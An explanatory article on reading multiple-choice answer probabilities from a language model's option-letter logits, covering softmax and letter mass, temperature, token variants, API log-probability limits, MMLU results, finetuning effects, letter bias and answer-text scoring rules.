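# Reading answer probabilities from a language model's option-letter logits

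## How option-letter logits become answer probabilities

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, predicts text one small piece at a time by computing a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers use these probabilities to give a model a multiple-choice test without having it write an answer. They give it a question with options lettered A to D, end the text where the answer belongs, and compare the probabilities of the four letters. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and the four probabilities show how strongly the model favours it over the other options.

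Letter scoring, which many papers call first-token probability or multiple choice prompting, needs no further training and only one pass through the model per question. Test builders use it to grade models. Other researchers use the four letters' probabilities to measure confidence or to forecast how a group of people would answer a survey. The arithmetic takes a few lines. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the letter B" and tracking the probability assigned to anything other than a letter.

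### From a prompt to a list of scores

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a letter together with the space before it. The full list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each option letter fits in a single token, so one prediction is enough to compare the options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably models answer, confirms that each letter from A to J is a single token in all of its main tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens.

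The best-known layout comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects that a team at UC Berkeley developed. Here is an invented question in that layout:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet in the solar system has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

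The prompt ends with "Answer:", so a letter is the natural continuation even though the prompt never asks for one. Evaluators usually put five solved questions first, each with its letter after "Answer:". Hugging Face, which runs a public ranking of models, explains in its blog post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that these examples make a model less likely to continue with something outside the options. With a chat model, software wraps the prompt in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and evaluators read the scores at the start of the model's reply.

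The models are causal, meaning that they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. A causal model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt. After "Which planet in the solar", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, presumably with "system" near the top. At the end of line A, it has not yet processed "Mercury", which appears in a later option. Letter scoring uses only the prediction at the last position, because that is the only position where the model has processed the question and all four options.

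This one-way reading can lower accuracy when the passage comes after the options. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 causal models reading-comprehension questions from four datasets. Letter scoring gave an average accuracy of 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. The last position can draw on the whole prompt in both layouts, but when the passage comes last, the model has already processed the options without it and cannot revise that processing. It therefore has to match the options to the evidence in one step at the end. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 percentage points.

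At the last position the model puts out one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be positive or negative and has no unit; a higher one means a more probable token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all the results, which makes them add up to one. Writing z_A for the logit of the token A, its probability in the full vocabulary is

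```
P(A) = exp(z_A) / Z
Z = the sum of exp(z_v) over every token v in the vocabulary
```

### Restricting the scores to the letters

Letter scoring applies the same function to four of the logits and ignores the rest:

```
p(A | letters) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D))
```

Suppose the astronomy prompt produces logits of 14 for A, 16 for B, 13 for C and 12 for D. Subtracting 16 from each keeps the numbers small, and the exponentials are then 0.135, 1, 0.050 and 0.018, which sum to 1.203. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the letter distribution, which is 0.11 for A, 0.83 for B (Mercury, the right answer), 0.04 for C and 0.02 for D.

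Subtracting 16 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. B's logit is 2 higher than A's, so B is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as A. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Those odds are the same in the letter distribution and in the full vocabulary, because within each distribution both tokens are divided by the same sum.

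The letter distribution always sums to one, even when the model was about to write something that is not a letter at all. To see what drops out, divide the top and bottom of the formula by Z:

```
p(A | letters) = P(A) / M
M = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)
```

The letter mass M is the share of the full vocabulary's probability that falls on the option letters. Suppose that in the astronomy example all other tokens together have three times the weight of B.

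| Next token | Logit | exp(logit − 16) | Letter distribution | Full-vocabulary probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| B | 16 | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| C | 13 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 12 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| All others | | 3.000 | | 0.71 |

The letter mass is 1.203 divided by 4.203, or 0.29, and B's probability in the full vocabulary is only 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 0.29 gives 0.83 again. If an evaluator reports only the 0.83, readers can't tell that 71% of the probability was on tokens other than the option letters.

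How much this matters depends on how the other 71% is distributed. If it is all on one token, say "The", then "The" is three times as probable as B and the model would begin its reply with it. If it is spread over ten thousand tokens, B is still the most probable token by a wide margin, and the model would most likely write B when asked for its top choice. The letter mass is 0.29 in both cases, so it helps to record the most probable token as well.

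A model's most probable next token may not be an option letter. Hugging Face illustrates this with an imaginary model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". MMLU's original scoring code compares only the four letters, so the model still earns the point if the right letter outranks the other three. HELM, an evaluation package from Stanford, scores the token the model would produce, so "Zygote" earns no point. Good prompts can make such cases rare. Hugging Face ran eight models through both packages, with five solved examples before each question. The MMLU scores differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, and for Meta's LLaMA-65B they were 63.6% and 63.7%. Chat models are more prone to the problem because many tend to open with a phrase before they name an option.

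A badly built prompt can push the total probability of the permitted answers almost to zero. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get a reading-comprehension question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The prompt quoted the question in full, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on the token A because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths, yet softmax over those five still returned an orderly forecast. Across 120 such prompts, a permitted number was never the most probable token.

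The forecasts were also no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models. The team then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the scores after those words. The AUC rose to 0.62, and the median probability mass on the permitted numbers rose from below one half to above it on all nine models they checked. They propose treating a mass below one half as a warning.

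A mass below that line is a reason to check the scores against known answers, but the odds between two very improbable tokens can still carry information. The same paper gives an example using lm-polygraph, a software library that asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". On MMLU questions, the median combined mass of "True" and "False" was about one ten-billionth or less on the Qwen3 models, which were mostly about to write an option letter. Yet when Guo and colleagues used the share of "True" within the pair as the score, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on the trivia test TriviaQA.

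### Temperature

Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before they apply the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. Higher temperatures shrink the differences between logits and flatten the distribution, and lower temperatures sharpen it. In the astronomy example, a temperature of 2 lowers B from 0.83 to 0.58, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the letters, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect any measure of confidence. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and programs handle a setting of exactly 0 by taking that token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's chat interface, gives a permitted range of 0 to 2.

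Researchers who read the logits themselves can use much higher temperatures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, used a default of 20, which would turn the astronomy figures into 0.25, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.23. They wanted the letter distribution to resemble the spread of opinion among 100 people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a question on which people often disagree. With a plain prompt, a Llama 3 chat model's flattened distribution was closer to the human spread than an even split over the three options was (a divergence of 0.23 against 0.36, where lower is closer). Mixtral's was further away than the even split, at 0.43, so flattening alone does not ensure a match with people.

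Chen and colleagues also tried dividing each raw logit by the sum of the raw logits, with no exponential. For the astronomy prompt, this gives B a share of 16/55, or 0.29. This method has a flaw, which is that the shares depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding 100 to all four logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers B's share under this method to 116/455, or 0.25.

Temperature affects the letter mass more than the letter distribution. In the earlier case, where 71% of the probability is spread evenly over ten thousand tokens, the letter mass falls from 0.29 to 0.01 at a temperature of 2, because each of those tokens becomes more likely relative to the letters. A program sampling at that temperature would get a letter about once in a hundred tries, although B would still be clearly more likely than any other letter.

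### Several tokens for one letter

A vocabulary usually has more than one token for the answer B: a bare "B", a "B" with a leading space, and a lowercase "b". Which one is most likely depends on the prompt. After "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space, but if the prompt ends in a space, the bare letter fits better. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two placements of the space because the choice can change a model's score.

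An evaluator can pick one variant or pool them. Pooling means adding probabilities. The next token can be only one of the variants, so the chance of getting any of them is the sum of their separate chances. Take a question where the contest is between A and B, with these invented logits:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit − 16) |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 16.0 | 1.000 |
| " A" (with a space) | 12.0 | 0.018 |
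| "B" | 15.5 | 0.607 |
| " B" (with a space) | 15.4 | 0.549 |

When only the bare letters are counted, A wins with 62% against 38%. After the spellings are pooled, A has a weight of 1.018 and B has 1.155, so B wins with 53%. The result changes because B's probability was divided between two spellings.

Adding the raw logits instead would be a mistake, because a sum of logits corresponds to a product of probabilities. In this example it gives the same winner, but with odds of 18 to 1 instead of the true 1.13 to 1. It can also give the wrong winner. If B had a third variant, "b", with a logit of 5, this would add almost nothing to B's probability, and the sums would be 28 for A and 35.9 for B. Subtracting 20 from every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but the sums would become −12 for A and −24.1 for B, making A the winner incorrectly.

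The tokens to pool need to be chosen carefully. "A" is also an English article, so part of its probability may belong to replies such as "A common mistake is...". When labels are in brackets, some tokenizers start every label with the same opening-bracket token, so a first-token score cannot distinguish the options. Guo and colleagues therefore look up each option's first token in the context of the actual prompt. When they add up the probability mass, they count each distinct token once, even if several options share it.

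### Getting hold of the numbers

Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it and read every logit. If a company runs the model on its own computers, the evaluator sees only what the company's interface returns, usually a short list of log-probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability in the full vocabulary. In the astronomy example, B's probability of 0.24 would appear as about −1.44, and A's 0.03 as −3.44. These differ by 2, as do the two logits, so an evaluator who finds all four letters on the list can compute the letter distribution exactly. Converting the four entries back into probabilities and adding them gives the letter mass.

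OpenAI returns at most the 20 most probable tokens for each position, and sometimes fewer than the user requested. When an option letter is missing from the list, the evaluator has to guess its probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* normalises over the letters that did appear, which effectively gives the missing ones zero probability. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, use a more elaborate rule from earlier research on opinion surveys. They subtract the total probability of the 20 listed tokens from one and share the remainder equally among the missing letters, but never give a missing letter more than the least probable letter on the list. Then they rescale the options' probabilities to sum to one.

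Suppose the top-20 list has A at 0.60, B at 0.25, C at 0.05 and 17 other tokens that total 0.07. D gets the remaining 0.03, and rescaling gives 0.65, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.03. This overstates D's probability. A token outside the top 20 cannot be more probable than the twentieth token, and the 17 others average about 0.004, so D's true probability is 0.004 at most. The error is small here because the letters have most of the probability, but it could be large when they have little. If no letter is on the list, Jian and colleagues assign equal probability to every option. An evaluator should flag those cases, because the model seems undecided between the options when it was going to write something else.

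At the end of 2026, the most capable commercial models largely do not support this method. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests and the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off by setting its effort to "none". The method therefore remains possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have that setting, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which lack it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model also does not support the older Completions interface, which continued plain text, such as the astronomy prompt, without turning it into a chat. Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format for its Claude models, but a September 2025 version of its documentation listed the log-probability field as ignored.

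When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its first token doesn't give the probability of its answer, because the answer comes at the end, after reasoning that may differ from one run to the next.

An evaluator who cannot get log-probabilities can have the model write its answer letter instead. For *MORABLES*, a test that asks for the moral of a fable, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to 0 where they could and took the first output token, stripped of spaces and line breaks, as the answer. On open models, they compared this method with reading the option tokens' probabilities and got equivalent results. The method identifies the model's chosen option but doesn't show how close the others came.

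Asking the question many times at a temperature of 1 estimates the whole distribution, because a token's probability is the share of runs in which it would come up. Jian and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities computed from the logits, using survey questions, four open models and 100 replies per prompt. The average similarity was 0.98, where 1 means identical distributions. Their prompts favoured this result because they included an instruction to answer with a single letter and three sums, such as "What is 1+1?", that showed the model how to reply, so little probability can have gone to tokens other than the letters.

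Sampling 100 replies takes 100 runs of the model, while letter scoring takes one, and the resulting estimates are coarse. With 100 replies, an estimate of B's 0.83 will typically be off by about 0.04, and an option with a true probability of 0.02 has a 13% chance of never appearing. If the model often replies with something other than a letter, fewer of the replies are usable. OpenAI's chat interface partly remedies this with a parameter that adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding 5 to the logit of each of the four letters in the astronomy example would raise the letter mass from 0.29 to 0.98 without changing the odds between the letters. Nearly every reply would then be usable, but the replies would no longer show how often the model would have written a letter without this change.

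## GPT-3 on the MMLU test: letter probabilities in place of finetuning

Until about 2020, researchers who wanted a language model to answer multiple-choice questions usually took a model already trained on large amounts of text and adjusted its weights on labelled examples of the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describe this supervised finetuning as the most common approach of recent years, typically requiring thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. A few months later, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the MMLU test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They scored GPT-3 on it using the probabilities of four answer letters, without changing the model's weights.

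### Two ways to finetune for multiple choice

One method adds a small classifier to the model. *BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's model of that name, applies it to SWAG, a set of 113,000 items that each ask for the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The method joins the sentence to each continuation, making four texts. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, h, and the classifier is another list, w, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the continuation's score, and a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. Training adjusts w and the model's weights together so that the right continuations score highest. According to *Two is Better than Many?* (2022), the first GPT model used the same method to choose story endings, and Hugging Face's software library used it for all multiple-choice tasks.

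Letter scoring needs no added classifier, because a language model already has a list of numbers, u, for every token in its vocabulary. It learned these lists in pretraining, and it computes each token's logit from them in the same way:

```
added classifier:   score of option i = w · h_i   (four texts, one new list w)
letter scoring:     logit of A = u_A · h          (one text, one existing list per letter)
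```

The added classifier also scores each option without the others in view, while letter scoring puts all four in one prompt.

The other way to finetune is to train the model to write the answer. UnifiedQA, a model built on Google's T5, learned this way from several existing question sets. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on MMLU, they took its answer to be the option that shared the most tokens with its output.

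### The test and its first results

Models were reaching near-human scores on new language tests within about a year of the tests' release, so Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU as a harder test. Students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The questions are multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to grade. Each subject has five solved examples and at least 100 test questions. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using real examination results where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

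Hendrycks and colleagues applied letter scoring to GPT-3 with prompts like the astronomy example. They added up to five solved questions to each prompt and used the same ones throughout a subject. Brown and colleagues had scored GPT-3 on other multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Finetuned on questions? | MMLU accuracy |
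|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, three smaller versions, few-shot | see below | no | 24.9% to 26.0% |
| ALBERT | 0.2 | yes | 27.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1 | yes | 27.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | yes | 32.4% |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 175 | no | about 37.7% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 | no | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA | 11 | yes, on other tests | 48.9% |

The largest GPT-3 scored well above chance, but its scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which involves more calculation. Its letter probabilities also poorly predicted how often it was right.

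UnifiedQA beat GPT-3 by five points with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A UnifiedQA model with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, almost the same as GPT-3. But finetuning alone did not ensure a good score. RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2 were all finetuned on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and on MMLU's own example and validation questions, yet RoBERTa and ALBERT barely beat guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues think UnifiedQA did better because its base model, T5, was pretrained on more text.

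These comparisons mix the effect of finetuning with differences in size and pretraining. Comparing GPT-3 with and without finetuning is cleaner. In the results list that Hendrycks and colleagues publish with the test, a finetuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scores 53.9%, ten points above its few-shot score. A finetuned version with 6.7 billion parameters scores 43.2%, nearly the same as the larger model's few-shot score. The list gives only scores, so it is unclear how closely the training questions resembled the test.

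The few-shot score of that 6.7-billion-parameter version is slightly uncertain. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes, and the MMLU paper assumed the first three had 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, later compared the three models' scores on other tests with those in the GPT-3 paper and found that they matched the scores of models with 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. An OpenAI index quoted in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* also pairs Curie with the 6.7-billion-parameter model. If Curie is that model, finetuning raised its score from 26.0% to 43.2%. If the MMLU paper's sizes are correct, the 6.7-billion-parameter model started at 24.9%, so the gain is at least 17 points either way.

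### MMLU scores since 2020

Scores rose faster than forecasters expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% when given five solved examples, above the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023. By 2026, leading models routinely exceeded 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), and the test no longer separated them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a curve to the best scores over time, and it levels off at 94%. Scores from different developers should be compared with care because developers often produce them in inconsistent ways, as Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*.

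Many developers have moved on to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares leading models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and they score between 86.0% and 91.0%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis now lists even MMLU-Pro as a legacy test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis extracts the chosen letter from the model's written reply.

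Researchers still use letter scoring on MMLU. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026) used it to check a model's general knowledge before and after finetuning on survey data.

### Reasons for leaving the weights unchanged

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining. They argue that people learn a subject mostly by reading and listening, and that a large bank of practice questions is a poor substitute. Their example is law, where one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes but fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions are available. A RoBERTa model finetuned on about 2,000 extra law questions reached 32.8% on MMLU's professional law questions. When they first trained the model on 1.6 million summaries of court cases before finetuning, it reached 36.1%. This small gain fits their argument, but a model with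 125 million parameters is too small to show what either kind of training would do for GPT-3.

Few-shot prompting also needs very little labelled data, which makes it possible to test subjects without a large question set. MMLU provides 285 solved examples in all, compared with 113,000 items in SWAG. UnifiedQA weakens this argument for prompting, because it scored higher than GPT-3 without training on any MMLU questions. Finetuning does need a large set of questions of the same general kind, but one set can serve all 57 subjects.

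A finetuned model can also learn patterns peculiar to a dataset. If the longest option is usually right in the training questions, the model can learn to choose long options. Test questions from the same source will have the same pattern, so the model can score well on them without knowing the answers. Brown and colleagues warn that finetuned models' scores may exaggerate their ability for this reason, even when those scores match human scores. The risk is smaller when the training and test questions come from different sources, as they did for UnifiedQA on MMLU.

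Brown and colleagues also wanted a model that could do many tasks with one set of weights. They tested the same GPT-3 on translation, arithmetic and trivia, changing only the prompt. This advantage is small for a test like MMLU, because a single finetuned UnifiedQA model also answered questions in every subject.

Letter scoring needs only one pass through the model per question, while BERT's classifier needs four, one for each option. A model finetuned to produce a letter also needs only one pass, and its prompt can be shorter because it doesn't need the solved examples used in few-shot prompts. Letter scoring therefore saves work mainly by avoiding finetuning, which an evaluator would have to repeat for every model in a comparison.

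### Knowledge and familiarity with the format

The main argument for finetuning is that an untuned model can fail a multiple-choice test either because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows the answer but can't give it as a letter. Brown and colleagues acknowledge a version of the second problem when they call some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard", since even a person may not understand what form the answer should take. On MMLU, five solved examples raised GPT-3's score by six points. Five examples can't teach much chemistry or law, so most of that gain probably came from making the task clearer.

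Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this familiarity matters. They tested 56 base models, which had trained only to predict text, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Some developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining in late 2023, so the team compared models from before and after November 2023. They fitted this equation to the scores:

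```
accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r
```

C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy does not improve with extra computation up to the threshold c, then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computation. On MMLU, θ was 7.3 percentage points.

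The team then finetuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from tests other than MMLU. The newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. Models with more pretraining computation still did better after finetuning, so the shared training had not made all the scores equal.

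This could still be a coincidence of timing, so the team recreated the gap by finetuning copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals, a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. When the team gave both groups the full training, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment changed only how the questions were asked. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, normally use answer-text scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full answers. Under that method, newer and older models with equal computation differed by about one point or less. When the team presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from letters to answer texts removed most of the newer models' lead there. If the lead came from memorised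 test questions or greater knowledge, it should have appeared under both methods, so skill with lettered options explains the pattern better.

The results may also help explain why the smaller GPT-3 models scored no better than guessing. Without finetuning, the older models in the study rose above chance at a pretraining computation of about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After finetuning on 64,000 questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is about 1.2 × 10²² operations for the version with 6.7 billion parameters and 3.2 × 10²³ for the largest. The smaller version is therefore almost at the threshold for models without finetuning and about 20 times above the threshold for finetuned ones. That agrees with its rise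 from about 26% to 43.2% with finetuning, and it suggests that the low few-shot score failed to reflect a good deal of the model's knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving all models the same finetuning before comparing them. A test without finetuning favours any model whose developer included similar questions in pretraining, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the pretraining data. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that a fair comparison generally takes significant finetuning, which the evaluator must pay for, and that there may not be enough suitable data for many tasks. The procedure also measures what a model can do after extra training, which may differ from what a user gets from the released model.

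### Letter bias after finetuning

A model finetuned to answer with a letter can still favour particular letters. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) finetuned two of Meta's Llama 2 models on 99,842 questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set, the same source that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. They rearranged the test so that the right answer was always A, then always B, and so on. A model that chose only by the content of the options would have scored the same each time.

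| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% |

Xue and colleagues measure selection bias as the average size of the change from the original score, which is 7.7 points for the 7B model and 3.8 for the 13B model. So the order of the options can affect scores even when every model in a comparison has had the same training.

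The team suspects that the training questions cause the bias. In CommonsenseQA, another test they used, right answers are spread almost evenly over the letters, and models finetuned on it had less bias (1.3 and 2.8 points). Right answers are less evenly spread in the MMLU training set. But A is the right answer least often there (22.2%), and the 7B model strongly favoured A, so the imbalance alone can't explain that preference.

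Xue and colleagues also blame weak symbol binding, meaning that the model does not reliably connect an option's content with its letter. Their remedy, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback, first trains the model to produce both the letter and the text of the right option, with extra weight on the letter. It then adds a false answer for each question by attaching a random letter to the text of a wrong option. Training lowers the false answer's probability until it is below a small threshold.

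On MMLU, the remedy cut the 7B model's bias from 7.7 to 2.7 points and raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 55.0%. The 13B model's bias fell from 3.8 to 3.0 points, and its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 60.0%. The team also tried a simpler alternative, giving the 7B model an extra copy of each training question with the options shuffled. This also cut the model's bias to 2.7 points, but its accuracy was 54.3%, about 100 fewer right answers on the 14,042 test questions than with the remedy.

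## Scoring the letter or scoring the answer text

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the top model, LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the paper that introduced it. The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, an open package of tests from EleutherAI. Hugging Face then scored the model on the same questions with other programs, and LLaMA-65B got 63.7% with HELM, compared with 48.8% with the Harness.

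To work out the model's answer, MMLU's original code compares the probabilities of the four letters, while HELM checks the letter that the model generates. As of January 2023, the Harness compared the probabilities of four strings, each with a letter and its full answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Original code (letters) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (letter plus answer) |
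|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower under the Harness than under the original code, and Falcon-40B scored 3.1 lower, but GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.1 higher and Falcon-7B 9.6 higher. These last two, the weak models, were near chance when scored on the letter and clearly above chance when scored on the answer text. Falcon-40B also replaced LLaMA-65B as the leader under the Harness. The prompts differed slightly, as the Harness left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. But the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts and gave similar scores, so the scoring rule is the more likely cause of a 15-point gap.

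The Harness's rule multiplies two probabilities:

```
P("B. answer text") = P("B.") × P(answer text | "B.")
```

The options are in the prompt, so a strong model should almost always copy B's text correctly after writing "B.", but small losses in probability add up over a long answer. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.4, and copies each later token with a probability of 0.98. If B's text has 30 tokens and A's has 5, B ends with 0.27 and A with 0.36, so A scores higher even though the letter B was more probable. In a weak model, the letters' probabilities probably have little to do with the right answer, and most of the useful information comes from the probability of the text. Contributors to the Harness soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the original.

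### How answer-text scoring works

The old Harness rule mixed the two methods, because its prompt listed the lettered options. In ordinary answer-text scoring, or cloze prompting, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator adds the full text of one option at a time.

The model doesn't write anything. The evaluator runs the question and an option through it together and looks up the probability it gave to each token of the option. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Such products quickly become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead:

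```
log P(answer | question) = sum of log P(token | question, earlier answer tokens)
```

When the answer text is scored, the model processes each option without the others. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options therefore cannot affect the result. Their length still can, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. In the puzzles of *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), the option "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, so the raw probability favours "moves" for a reason unrelated to the puzzle.

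Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. Another correction divides the answer's probability by the probability it has without the question:

```
raw:            log P(answer | question)
per token:      log P(answer | question) / number of tokens
per character:  log P(answer | question) / number of characters
ratio:          log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") ]
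```

The ratio measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, so many papers call this rule PMI.

The choice of rule can decide the result. Take a question from the test CommonsenseQA: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a cup, a puddle, a coffee cup and a whirlpool bath. With invented probabilities and token counts, the four rules pick four different answers:

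| Option | Tokens | P with question | Log | Log per token | Log per character | P without question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 0.004 | **−5.52** | −5.52 | −1.84 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Puddle | 2 | 0.002 | −6.21 | **−3.11** | −1.04 | 0.0005 | 4 |
| Coffee cup | 2 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | −3.80 | **−0.76** | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | 0.00002 | −10.82 | −3.61 | −0.77 | 0.000001 | **20** |

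"Cup" has the highest raw probability. "Puddle" scores highest per token. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens is the same as taking a root of the probability, and for "Puddle" the square root of 0.002 is about 0.045. "Coffee cup" scores slightly higher than the others per character. "Whirlpool bath", the sensible answer, is the least probable of the four, but it is 20 times more probable with the question than without it.

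GPT-3's developers mostly divided an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* objects that the score then depends on the tokenizer. Two models could give every text the same probability and still get different scores because they split it into different tokens. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness therefore divided by the number of bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte, while a Hindi or Thai letter takes three. The Harness's current documentation describes separate scores that use characters, bytes and mutual information.

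Dividing by length can also overcorrect. The later tokens of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the phrase's average score. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that the correction often creates a bias toward longer answers, and proposes a rule based on an explicit assumption about typical answer length. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, most models scored lower after length normalisation on a task whose options differed only slightly in length. *Consistency Without Alignment* compared three rules and found that they selected the same option only 58.0% of the time in one case and 63.4% in another.

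Answer-text scores can also be turned into a distribution over the options. In an example from Ding (2026, *JET*), dividing two answer probabilities, 0.06 and 0.02, by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. These shares change if someone adds an option or lists one twice.

### Synonyms that compete for probability

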